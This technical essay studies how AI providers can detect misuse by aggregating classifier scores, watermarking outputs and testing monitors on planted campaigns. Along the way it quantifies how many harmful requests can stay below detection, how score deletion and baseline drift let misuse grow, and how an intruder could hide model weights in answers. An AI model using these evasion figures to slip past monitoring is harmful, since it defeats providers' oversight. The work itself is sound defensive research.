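Unlike thermal noise in a receiver or ordinary users, a misuser can change their behavior to confuse a monitor, so a detection rate measured on past misuse may not hold for people who know about the monitor. Radio theorists deal with this problem by calculating an upper bound on how much any sender could transmit, by any method, before the best possible detector would notice.

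### The square-root law for radio

Militaries long used spread spectrum to hide transmissions, but nobody had worked out how much information it could hide, according to Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2019) in *Low Probability of Detection Communication*. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) found the limit for white noise in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, a warden listens to a noisy channel and tries to decide whether a sender is transmitting. The warden knows the noise level and the sender's general method, but not the secret codebook that the sender and receiver share.

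A transmission counts as hidden if the warden's rates of false alarms and misses add up to at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Pure guessing gives a sum of 1, so an ε of 0.1 means the warden does little better than guessing. Bash and colleagues proved that the number of bits a sender can hide over *n* uses of the channel grows only as √n. If the sender tries to hide more, then as *n* grows, either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

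The reason is the same square-root rule that produces processing gain. If the noise has a variance of 1, its total energy over 10,000 uses averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. For an ε of 0.1, the sender can add an energy of about 28 under the proof, a fifth of that standard deviation. Over a million uses, the standard deviation is 1,414 and the sender can add about 283. A hundred times as many uses therefore allow only ten times as much energy, so the power in each use has to fall to a tenth. If the receiver's noise is as strong as the warden's, the sender can transmit about 20 bits over 10,000 uses and 200 bits over a million.

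The law describes very large *n*, but *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern for limited numbers of uses. As the number of uses rises, the permitted power per use falls, but the total permitted power rises.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, July 2026) extends the law to a channel that also carries public transmissions. The warden uses all the information it could physically obtain to estimate the public signals, subtracts the estimate and tests what remains. The number of bits that can stay hidden still grows as √n, but the multiplier now depends on all the noise left after the subtraction, including the error in the subtraction. If that error is as strong as the noise in the warden's receiver, twice as many bits can stay hidden as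 with no error.

### The same law for hidden messages and extra packets

Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking file, such as a photograph. Andrew Ker conjectured a square-root law for it in 2005 and first proved one in 2006. His 2010 talk, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a short version of the argument. If a file has 10,000 independent bits, half of them ones on average, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 50. If bits used for the message are ones 60% of the time, a message that uses 500 bits raises the expected count by 50, or one standard deviation. In a file of a million bits, the standard deviation is 500, so a shift of one standard deviation takes 5,000 message bits.

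*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), by Ker and colleagues, tested four real detection methods on files and messages of various sizes, and the results followed the law closely. The law also holds for files in which each pixel depends on its neighbour, so it does not require pixels to be completely independent.

The square-root limit applies only if hiding leaves some trace. If altered files have exactly the same statistics as unaltered ones, the hidden amount can grow in proportion to file size. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers this unlikely for photographs and other digital media, because nobody knows their statistics perfectly. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) found that the limit also disappears in radio if a mixture of other symbols can perfectly imitate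 silence.

The result closest to counting requests is in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, by Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019). Their warden sees when each packet arrives on a computer network but can't tell who sent it. If packets arrive at random and 10,000 are expected, chance variation in the count has a standard deviation of 100. With about 25 extra packets, the warden's error rates would add up to 0.9. If a million packets were expected, about 250 extra packets would give the same total. Soltani and colleagues proved that the number of extra packets that can stay hidden grows as the square root of the traffic for a broad class of arrival patterns, as long as the warden knows the pattern.

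### The law in numbers of requests

None of these proofs is about AI services, so applying them to misuse is an analogy, and it needs several assumptions. The provider adds up the scores of N requests, K of them harmful. Each harmful request has a d′ of 0.358, the scores are independent, and the provider knows the ordinary average exactly. By the dilution formula, the total has a d′ of K × 0.358/√N. Detection reaches the usual target, 90% at one false alarm in a million, when this equals 6.03, so

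K ≈ 17·√N.

In 10,000 requests, about 1,700 harmful ones (17%) can stay below the target. In a million, about 17,000 (1.7%) can. As traffic grows, more harmful requests can stay below the target, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

A misuser who stays just below this count still runs a substantial risk of detection. The provider has about a 41% chance of detecting misuse at three quarters of the count, and about a 4% chance at half of it. By the stricter standard of the radio proofs, with an ε of 0.1, the hidden count is only about 0.7·√N, or 70 in 10,000.

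A better rule for combining the same scores would barely help, since in a large pool even the ideal rule lowers the multiplier only from 16.8 to 16.3. But raising the classifier's AUC from 0.60 to 0.76 lowers it to about 6. The provider can also subtract whatever it can predict, as Ahmadi and colleagues' warden does. If the time of day and the type of account explained half the variance in ordinary scores, removing their effect would lower the multiplier from 17 to 12.

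The law describes the number of harmful requests, not how much a misuser gains from each, and one answer may be as useful as a thousand others. In radio, noise at the receiver limits how much a faint signal can convey, but a misuser reads every answer clearly, as the recipient of a steganographic message does.

The square-root law also depends on the assumption that every harmful request carries the same evidence. If the requests carry none, as was nearly true in the hardest cases that Sun and colleagues built, the law sets no limit on how much misuse can stay hidden.

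Some harmful requests may carry almost no evidence of misuse, even when the average one carries some. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes this problem in collections of images. Earlier experiments, in which sender and warden used the same detector, found that the amount of hidden data grew roughly as the 0.85 power of the number of images, for collections of up to 16,000. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in images allows about 50 times as much hidden data, compared with ten times under square-root growth. The likely cause is that the detector hardly responds to changes in some images. When sender and warden used different detectors, the exponent was generally lower, regardless of who had the better detector. A provider should therefore measure how evidence varies among harmful requests before assuming that hidden misuse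 can grow only as the square root of traffic.

### What an uncertain baseline allows

The square-root law fails if the warden doesn't know the noise level, because a sender below the SNR wall can keep transmitting at the same power no matter how long the warden listens. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) states that the amount the sender can hide can then grow in proportion to *n*. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem for the same reason.

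For a provider, the uncertainty is the possible drift δ in the ordinary average. Adding the 2δ limit to the calculation gives the harmful count at which detection reaches its target even in the worst case:

K ≈ (2δ/0.358)·N + 17·√N.

With a drift of 0.01 standard deviations, the first term is 5.6% of N.

| Requests in the pool | Harmful count at the target, baseline known | Harmful count at the target, drift of 0.01 |
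|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1,700 (17%) | about 2,200 (22%) |
| 100,000 | about 5,300 (5.3%) | about 10,900 (10.9%) |
| 1 million | about 17,000 (1.7%) | about 73,000 (7.3%) |
| 100 million | about 170,000 (0.17%) | about 5.8 million (5.8%) |

In small pools, chance variation is the main obstacle, and a drift of 0.01 makes little difference. Beyond about 91,000 requests, drift matters more than chance variation, so the provider gains more from a better baseline than from more data. Reducing the drift to 0.001 would lower the permanently hidden share from 5.6% to 0.56%.

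The 5.6% exaggerates what a misuser could safely hide, because it assumes that the baseline has drifted as far as possible in the misuser's favour. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) criticized earlier radio results for the same assumption, and instead averaged the warden's errors over all the noise levels that might occur. With an uncertainty of 1 dB either way, the signal can be at most about 0.037 times the nominal noise power if the warden's average error rates are to sum to 0.9. That is about one-twelfth of the SNR wall.

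The same reasoning applies to scores. Suppose the drift is equally likely to take any value between −0.01 and 0.01. A provider with unlimited data can set its alarm at the highest average that ordinary groups reach, so they never trigger it. The alarm would then catch half of the groups in which 2.8% of requests are harmful and a tenth of those in which 0.56% are. At an ε of 0.1, only about 0.56% can stay hidden, but this share does not shrink as traffic grows. In 100 million requests, it amounts to 560,000, compared with about 7,000 if the provider knew the baseline exactly.

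*Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) considers a warden who observes many time slots, only some of which may contain a transmission. By comparing the slots, the warden can often hold the sender to the square-root law even without knowing the noise level. A provider does something similar when it compares an account with others like it in the same hour.

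### Sustained campaigns and short tasks

The square-root law is most useful against misuse that needs large volumes, such as copying a model by collecting its answers. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic described had a d′ of 0.358, and the provider could not link any of the accounts, so it had to look for the excess in its total traffic. With a known baseline, the 16 million exchanges would stay below the target only if total traffic were at least about 900 billion requests. With a drift of 0.01, about 280 million requests would be enough to hide them.

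An alarm of this kind would show that the traffic contains misuse, but not which accounts are responsible. Finding them still requires linking requests, which also makes the pool smaller. In a linked group of a million requests with a known baseline, 17,000 harmful ones are enough to reach the target.

The law also assumes that the monitor keeps all past evidence. Wang and colleagues note that a sender can't keep repeating a hidden transmission, because each repetition makes detection more likely. That holds only if the warden combines the evidence from every repetition. Suppose a group of accounts sends 1,000 requests a day. If the provider keeps a full year of scores, the harmful count reaches the target at about 10,200. If it deletes scores after 30 days, about 2,900 harmful requests can stay hidden in each window, or about 35,000 over the year. Deleting old scores therefore lets the hidden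 amount grow in proportion to time, even when the provider knows the baseline perfectly.

A harmful task that takes only a handful of requests may be complete before there are enough of them to detect. Ten requests with a d′ of 0.358 each have a total d′ of 1.13, even if the provider links them correctly and no ordinary requests dilute them. The chance of detection is then about one in 7,000 at a false-positive rate of one in a million, and still only 12% at a rate of 1%. To reach the usual target, the classifier would need an AUC of about 0.91 on each request with ten requests, and about 0.99 with three.

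Adding up evidence can still help if short tasks recur. One person who carries out a hundred tasks of ten requests each has sent a thousand harmful requests, and a provider that can link those requests can treat them as one campaign. When many people attempt the same task, grouping requests by content may reveal the pattern and let the provider refuse later attempts. Neither approach stops the first successful attempt, so if a single success could cause serious harm, the provider needs a defence that works on individual requests or restricts access to the capability.

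### Delay and expense

Slowing a misuser down can be valuable even if the provider never detects them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this idea. It considers an attacker who has taken over a language model's server and hides the model's weights (the numbers that define it) in ordinary answers. This attacker is an intruder rather than a customer, but faces a similar choice between moving quickly and staying undetected.

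A language model chooses its words partly at random, using a number called a seed. A separate, trusted machine can therefore rerun the model with the same seed and check whether it produces the same text. Small differences in how computers round numbers prevent a perfect match, which leaves an attacker a little room to hide data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is uncertain because the paper gives it as 10⁻² in the abstract and 10⁻² percent in the introduction.

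Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of model theft. A fast theft is over before people can intervene, for example because many servers each leak a small part. An intermediate one lasts days or weeks, which gives staff time to detect and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. Their defence aims to leave attackers only the slow option.

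The square-root law gives a similar delay for misuse. The table shows the minimum time a group of accounts sending 1,000 requests a day would need to include a given number of harmful requests without reaching the detection target. It assumes the provider keeps every score.

| Harmful requests | Least time, baseline known | Least time, drift of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 353 days | 89 days |
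| 100,000 | about 97 years | about 4 years |

With a known baseline, hiding ten times as many harmful requests takes a hundred times as long. If the baseline drifts, the time eventually grows only in proportion to the number of harmful requests. In both cases, doubling the group's traffic halves this delay, so a delay that is adequate today may become too short as the service grows.

The same figures imply that a group must send at least 353,000 or so requests in total, about 35 for each harmful one, to keep 10,000 harmful requests below the target with a known baseline. With a known baseline, this ratio keeps rising with the size of the campaign, but with a drift of 0.01 it never exceeds about 18. Sending this many requests is expensive for a misuser who has to pay for the whole group, but much less so if the ordinary requests come from other people, as on a stolen or shared account.

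How much a delay helps depends on what the misuser wants. Someone stealing a model's weights may gain little until the copy is nearly complete, and by then a newer model may have replaced the stolen one. Someone training a model on another model's answers can use each batch as it arrives, so a delay reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. Dangerous technical knowledge may be as useful next year as it is today, so delaying access mainly gives others time to prepare.

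The provider can also use the time to improve its classifier. If 10,000 of a million pooled requests are harmful, the classifier with an AUC of 0.60 has about a 12% chance of detecting the misuse at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. If the provider has kept the text and later trains a classifier with an AUC of 0.76, it can rescore the same requests and will almost certainly detect the misuse.

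## Marking the model's outputs with a secret code

A provider can put a spreading code into its model's answers, though not into its users' requests. It adds a faint pattern that depends on a secret key, and later looks for that pattern in published text or in another model. Like the intended receiver of a spread-spectrum signal, the provider knows exactly what to add up. It also has a reliable baseline, because it chose the pattern at random and can calculate how often unmarked text would match it by chance.

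### From marked pictures to marked text

The idea comes from copyright protection for pictures, sound and film. In *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*, Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997) proposed adding a long sequence of random numbers to a picture, one to each of the frequency components that matter most to how it looks, because compression and copying tend to preserve those components. To check a copy, the owner subtracts the original picture, multiplies what remains by the same random numbers and adds up the products. If 1,000 components carry the mark, and the mark in each is a fifth as strong as the damage to the copy, the total is 0.2 × √1,000, or about 6.3, standard deviations above chance.

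A text watermark can't shift a word slightly, so it acts on the model's partly random choice between words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" could both come next. The watermark uses the key to influence many such choices.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a widely used scheme in 2023. It has four steps:

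1. The service combines the last few tokens with the secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as half, on a "green list". The list changes with the preceding tokens.
3. The service slightly raises the probability of every green token and then picks the next token as usual.
4. To check a text, the detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the prompt or the model.

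In the third step, the service multiplies each green token's probability by a constant and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the green tokens together had half the probability, a factor of 1.22 raises their share to 55%. If one token already has nearly all the probability, the factor changes the probabilities very little.

For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector computes

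z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. With an even split and 55% green tokens, this becomes

z = 0.05T / (0.5·√T) = 0.1·√T.

An unmarked text of 1,600 tokens has 800 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A marked text averages about 880, which is a z of 4. An unmarked text scores that high about once in 32,000 times, but a threshold of 4 would miss about half of the marked texts of this length. Detecting 90% of marked texts with a false alarm rate of one in a million takes about 3,600 tokens. Each token has a d′ of only 0.1, less than a third of the d′ per request for the classifier with an AUC of 0.60, but a few long answers contain enough tokens to make up for it.

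### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

Favouring green tokens changes how often the model uses certain words. Newer schemes avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, compares the method to tossing a coin with a secret number generator. The results look like fair tosses, but anyone with the secret can reproduce the sequence. An ordinary coin would match 12 tosses of that sequence in a row only about once in 4,100 tries.

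In the version that Mistral and Meta use, the key assigns each candidate token *v* a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token a probability of pᵥ, the service picks the token with the largest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ).

Over many random keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The detector recalculates R for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, each term averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Where the model had two equally likely tokens, the chosen token had the larger of two random numbers, which raises the average to 1.5. If every position were like that, 64 tokens would be enough for a z-score of 4. Where one token was almost certain, the average stays at about 1 and the position adds only noise.

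*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which gives more weight to positions where the model was uncertain. In 6,000 quality comparisons of marked and unmarked answers, 79% were ties, and the marked answer won 643 times and lost 620. Coding scores fell by about two points, mostly because of small formatting omissions, but changing the random seed or the key caused differences of similar size.

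These schemes make the model's answers less varied. With a single key, the same prompt always produces the same answer. *TextSeal* restores some variety by switching randomly between two keys, and Mistral's system picks a hidden set of keys for each request. Both make detection somewhat harder, because whoever runs the detector doesn't know which key the service used.

Text watermarks are now widely used because the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way since August 2026. Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that also changes only the randomness. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies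 with significant limitations."

### Short, edited and mixed text

Published detection rates come from different models and kinds of text, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how much evidence a single passage can provide. OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

| Source | Text | False-positive rate | Marked texts detected |
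|---|---|---|---|
| Rijo, on OpenAI's mark | 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| Rijo, on OpenAI's mark | The same, with a quarter of the words changed | 1% | 17% |
| Sander and colleagues, *TextSeal* | Answers in five languages, about 150 tokens on average | 0.1% | 63% |
| Mistral | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91% to 95% |

If OpenAI's mark follows the square-root rule, detecting 90% of marked texts with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would take about 725 tokens of unedited text, or about 3,900 tokens if a quarter of the words had changed.

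Editing removes a larger share of the evidence than the share of words it changes, because the pattern at each position depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on the two preceding tokens, a token still provides evidence only when all three are unchanged. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random therefore leaves 0.75³, or 42%, of the evidence. If the scores follow bell curves, OpenAI's drop from 80% to 17% implies that a similar share of the original signal remained, about 43%.

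Facts, sums and most code carry little of the mark to begin with because, as Anthropic points out, they leave few free choices. When Claude only proofreads a text, only Claude's corrections can carry the mark. A translation by Claude is fully marked, because Claude chooses every word.

Unmarked text around a marked passage dilutes the evidence, just as ordinary requests dilute the evidence of misuse in an account. *TextSeal* tested this by placing 400 marked tokens in longer and longer Wikipedia texts. A test of the whole document stopped finding the mark at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A search through sections of different lengths, corrected for the number of sections tried, still found it in a document of 12,000 tokens. The search began to fail when the 400 tokens were split into five pieces.

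### How the mark passes into another model

A model trained on marked answers learns their slight preference for certain tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a provider can detect this trace. The trace exists only for sequences of tokens that occurred in the marked training data, because green lists for different sequences are unrelated. This makes it hard to detect in the suspect model's ordinary output.

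If the provider has access to the suspect model's predictions, it feeds marked text through the model, records the most likely token at each position, and counts how many of these tokens are green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) uses the same test for documents that a language model has marked by rewording them. If the provider can only send prompts to the suspect model, it has to count green tokens in the answers, focusing on sequences likely to have appeared in the training data.

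The 2024 experiments used 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, written by the open model Llama 2. The mark was strong, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and each green token's probability multiplied by about 20 before rescaling. The team trained an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The p-value is the chance of so strong a trace without any marked training data:

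| Access to the suspect model | Provider kept the answers used in training | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Predictions | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Predictions | No | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Answers only | No | about 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

A provider that keeps its answers can test the exact sequences that the suspect model learned. Linking the accounts that collected the training data also helps, because otherwise the provider has to test a large set of answers, most of them irrelevant. When 5% of the training data was marked and the tester had access to the model's predictions, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if only 0.1% of the tested answers had gone into training, and about 10⁻¹⁶ if 5% had.

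The strength of the trace also depends on the mark's design. In a test where all the training data was marked, green lists based on one preceding token gave a typical p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for two tokens and 0.04 for four. Longer sequences repeat less often, so the suspect model has fewer chances to learn each one. Further training on human-written text weakened the trace but did not erase it, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

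### Recent tests on distillation

The *TextSeal* experiments applied the same idea to reasoning, which is valuable for training other models. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model wrote marked solutions to mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter student model trained on the 2,352 solutions that passed a quality check. The test for the mark gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ with extra weight on uncertain positions.

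These figures correspond to a z of about 19 and 22, but the trace in each prediction was tiny. The tests scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct tokens, so the d′ per token was about 0.015, equivalent to an AUC of 0.504. The conditions were very favourable for detection, since all the training data was marked and the researchers had both the exact solutions and the student's predictions. The mark did not make the solutions less useful for training. The student's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked solutions.

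Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a mark specifically to survive training. The ordinary green-list method boosts every green token equally, including many that a student would hardly ever use. Their method estimates which changes would teach the student most, using a stand-in model because the provider doesn't know the real student. It adjusts the logarithm of each token's probability in proportion to

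q·(g − L),

where *q* is the stand-in's probability for the token, *g* is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the stand-in's total probability for green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a *q* of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2 and one with a *q* of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. A token off the list with a *q* of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.2.

On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. This is a clear improvement, but one innocent model in a hundred could still produce such a result. The much smaller p-values for *TextSeal* aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues mainly tested text the student had not trained on and used a formula that overstates the p-value.

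Their method also lowers the quality of answers when the mark is strong, so they suggest marking only the answers to requests that look like attempts to copy the model. A provider could do this on much weaker suspicion than it would need to suspend an account. But the student's other training data would then dilute the trace. In their tests, the trace weakened as the marked share fell, and at very small shares their method lost its advantage over the ordinary green list.

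### False matches

The calculation of chance matches assumes that each token provides new evidence. If 60 of a text's 100 tokens are green when 50 would be expected by chance, z is 2. Counting the same text ten times gives 600 out of 1,000 and raises z to 6.3, although the evidence hasn't changed. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) warns of this problem when an owner sends a suspect model many similar questions and gets overlapping answers.

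Copying causes a related error. If the prompt contains marked text, a model may repeat phrases from it and appear to prefer green tokens, even if the model never trained on marked data. In 2024, Sander and colleagues tested models that had not trained on marked data, for which the average p-value should be about 0.5. When they scored only the models' answers and did not exclude copied sequences, the average was below 10⁻³⁰. It rose to 0.42 when they counted each sequence once and ignored those already in the prompt.

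*TextSeal* tested its detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found false-positive rates close to the calculated ones, down to about one in 10,000. At a p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁰, chance is not a plausible explanation, and a mistake in the test or an innocent source of marked text is a much bigger concern.

### What a match can establish

A match in a text is evidence that the marked model helped produce it, but doesn't show whether the model wrote the text or only edited or translated it. Anthropic says its mark contains no information about the user, organization or conversation, so a match also doesn't reveal who made the request.

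A match in another model is evidence that the model trained on marked text. Its developer may have collected that text from the provider's service against the rules, or may have found it on public websites or received it from contractors who used a chatbot. Innocent matches will probably become more common as more services mark their outputs and more public text carries marks. A provider could check whether public text explains a match by testing other models trained on public text from the same period. Account records can also help show where the text came from, as in the distillation campaigns Anthropic traced through its monitoring.

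The provider must also add the mark before sending out the answers, so a mark introduced today can't reveal the use of answers collected last year. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes this limitation.

For most other misuse, the provider never gets anything to test, because someone who reads an answer and acts on it, or runs the resulting code privately, doesn't publish the text or train a model on it. A watermark can therefore help against copying and some kinds of published fraud or propaganda, but the provider still has to detect private misuse from the requests.

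## Testing the monitor on planted campaigns and known cases

A provider can calculate how many requests its monitor needs to detect a campaign, but it has to test the monitor on traffic to learn whether the calculation holds. Cases the provider has already caught are a poor test because they leave out everything the monitor missed. The provider can instead plant campaigns in recorded traffic, so that it knows what the monitor should find.

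### Planting a campaign

The test runs on a replayed copy of past traffic, so nobody receives a harmful answer and no false alarm affects a customer. It has six steps:

1. Collect harmful tasks already divided into requests, and sort them into families, such as all the tasks that serve one kind of fraud.
2. Use some families to train the classifier and set the threshold, and reserve the others for the test.
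3. Insert each reserved task into the traffic as a campaign, with a chosen number of harmful requests, harmful share and number of accounts.
4. Write down the predicted detection rate for each combination.
5. Run the monitor, and count the campaigns it catches and the other accounts it flags.
6. Repeat the test on traffic from other weeks.

Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. For a campaign of 1,000 harmful requests, the worked example predicts these results at a false-positive rate of one in a million, if the monitor can't link the accounts:

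| Accounts | Harmful share of their requests | d′ of each account's total | Chance of catching at least one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11.3 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 100% | 3.6 | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.1% |

Reserving whole families matters because a random split puts pieces of the same task in both the training and the test data. The monitor can then succeed by recognizing a task from training, an error called leakage. Writing style can also cause leakage. If one language model writes all the harmful requests and people write all the ordinary ones, the monitor may only learn to tell the model's writing from people's. The provider should therefore use several writers and insert harmless requests from the same writers for comparison.

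The ordinary accounts should include people whose work resembles misuse, such as security researchers, fraud investigators and teachers who prepare lessons about scams or poisons. The provider needs to measure the false-positive rate separately for each group, because the overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a security researcher and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. These errors add only one in a million to the overall rate, but on a service with a billion accounts, 1,000 researchers would be wrongly flagged.

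The test weeks should differ too, for example by including exams, a holiday and the days after a widely reported cyberattack. The threshold should come from an earlier week than the test traffic, as it would in real use.

Replayed traffic also contains real misuse that nobody has found. To show with 95% confidence that false positives are rarer than one in a million, the provider needs about three million innocent accounts with no false alarms. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, a sample of that size includes about 30 misusers, and a monitor that detects 90% of them would flag about 27. Counting those 27 as errors would give a false-positive rate of nine in a million. Staff therefore have to review the alarms on accounts outside the planted campaigns.

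The margin of error for the detection rate depends on the number of campaigns, not the number of requests. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 campaigns, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 140 campaigns. As Corll warned, these must come from separate tasks.

### Comparing the measured gain with the prediction

The provider can check the square-root rule by measuring d′ for totals of different sizes. If the scores are independent, d′ doubles whenever the number of requests quadruples. A correlation of 0.01 between an account's requests changes the result considerably, but only for large totals:

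| Requests added | d′ with independent scores | d′ with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

A test with ten requests per account would probably miss this correlation, because it lowers d′ by only 4% at that number of requests. The test should therefore sum as many requests per account as the monitor will.

Running the same campaigns with three groupings helps separate the sources of error. In the first run, the provider gives the monitor the correct grouping, which tests the scores and the rule for combining them. In the second, the monitor forms its own groups, and any drop in detection from the first run comes from linkage errors. In the third, the provider scatters the harmful requests at random across unrelated accounts. If the monitor still flags many of them, it is reacting to conspicuous single requests,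 and accumulating scores contributes little.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain levels off as requests are added | Correlation or drift | Repeat the test within one week; if the gain still levels off, suspect correlation within accounts |
| The monitor catches most campaigns, but nearly all its alarms are false | Misuse is rare (the base rate) | Recalculate the share of true alarms for the real number of misusers |
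| The monitor succeeds only on familiar wording | Leakage | Reserve whole task families and remove text that the planted requests share |
| Detection is good with the correct grouping and poor with the monitor's own | Missed or wrong links | Count how many of a campaign's accounts end up together |
| Detection collapses when ordinary requests surround the harmful ones | Dilution | Try a rule that gives more weight to high scores |
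| False alarms cluster in one profession or customer | A poorly matched comparison group | Compare these accounts with others that do similar work |
| The false-alarm rate is right one month and wrong the next | Drift in ordinary use | Recalibrate on recent traffic that staff have checked |
| Correct alarms come after the task is complete | The monitor needs too many requests | Compare the number needed with the length of the task |

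The second symptom is easy to overlook because test data usually contain far more misuse than real traffic. If half the test accounts are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 99% of its alarms are correct. The same calculation earlier gave only 0.09% for a service where one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser.

### Password guessing at a research laboratory

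Computer security has long tested methods that combine evidence from many sources. Attackers often try to guess passwords for SSH, a protocol for logging in to computers remotely. When they spread the guesses over many machines, each machine fails to log in only a few times, much like a user who has forgotten a password. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) searched for such campaigns in eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

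They first removed the machines that a simple filter would catch, those with at least 20 failures on one server within an hour and no success. They divided the laboratory's remaining password logins into blocks of 100 and counted the failures in each block, regardless of who had made them. Ordinary blocks averaged 7 failures, and they wanted to detect a rise to 17. A CUSUM subtracted 12, the halfway point, from each count and raised an alarm when the running total exceeded 20. A rise to 17 failures would trigger it after about five blocks, or one day's logins.

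Ordinary login failures were not independent. If every login independently had a 7% chance of failing, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 2.6, but the value fitted to the records was 4.2. A correlation of just 0.018 between logins in the same block would explain the difference. Some users mistype more than others, and someone who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. Javed and Paxson therefore used the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation.

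The detector raised more false alarms than its threshold implied. The threshold should have given one false alarm per 3,720 blocks, which at five blocks a day is about one every two years, or four in eight years. The paper's expected count of 16 apparently comes from mistaking one alarm every two years for two a year. On records cleaned of attacks, the detector raised 12 false alarms, about three times the corrected figure of four. The failure rate also varied from year to year, which may account for some of the excess.

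On the full records, the detector found 99 periods of apparently coordinated guessing, nine of which were false alarms. The site-wide count showed that an attack was under way, but not which machines were involved. To identify them, Javed and Paxson set aside users with earlier successful logins and looked for machines that tried the same servers or usernames. They did part of this by hand. The 90 real periods belonged to 35 campaigns, with 9,306 attacking machines in total. The procedure wrongly classified only 37 harmless machines as attackers.

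The site-wide total was essential for detecting only a few of these campaigns. A monitor that counted each machine's failures across all the laboratory's servers could have caught many of the others. The paper names three campaigns that per-machine counts would have missed. In one, 1,734 machines each averaged fewer than six attempts an hour. Two of the 35 campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of those two. Nobody has a complete list of the attacks in those years, so the detector's miss rate is unknown.

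An AI provider could use a similar count only within a small pool of requests, because the method tests for a change in about a tenth of all logins. A campaign could plausibly make up a tenth of the traffic from one customer or on one subject, but very few would make up a tenth of a large service's total traffic.

Shared tools can also link attacking machines. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr assume that attackers probably run the same software on all their machines, since this is simpler and cheaper than using different programs.

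### Coordinated accounts at Facebook

Liking a Facebook page is ordinary, but several hundred accounts that like the same pages in the same hours, week after week, are probably under common control. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's SynchroTrap, which looks for this kind of similarity.

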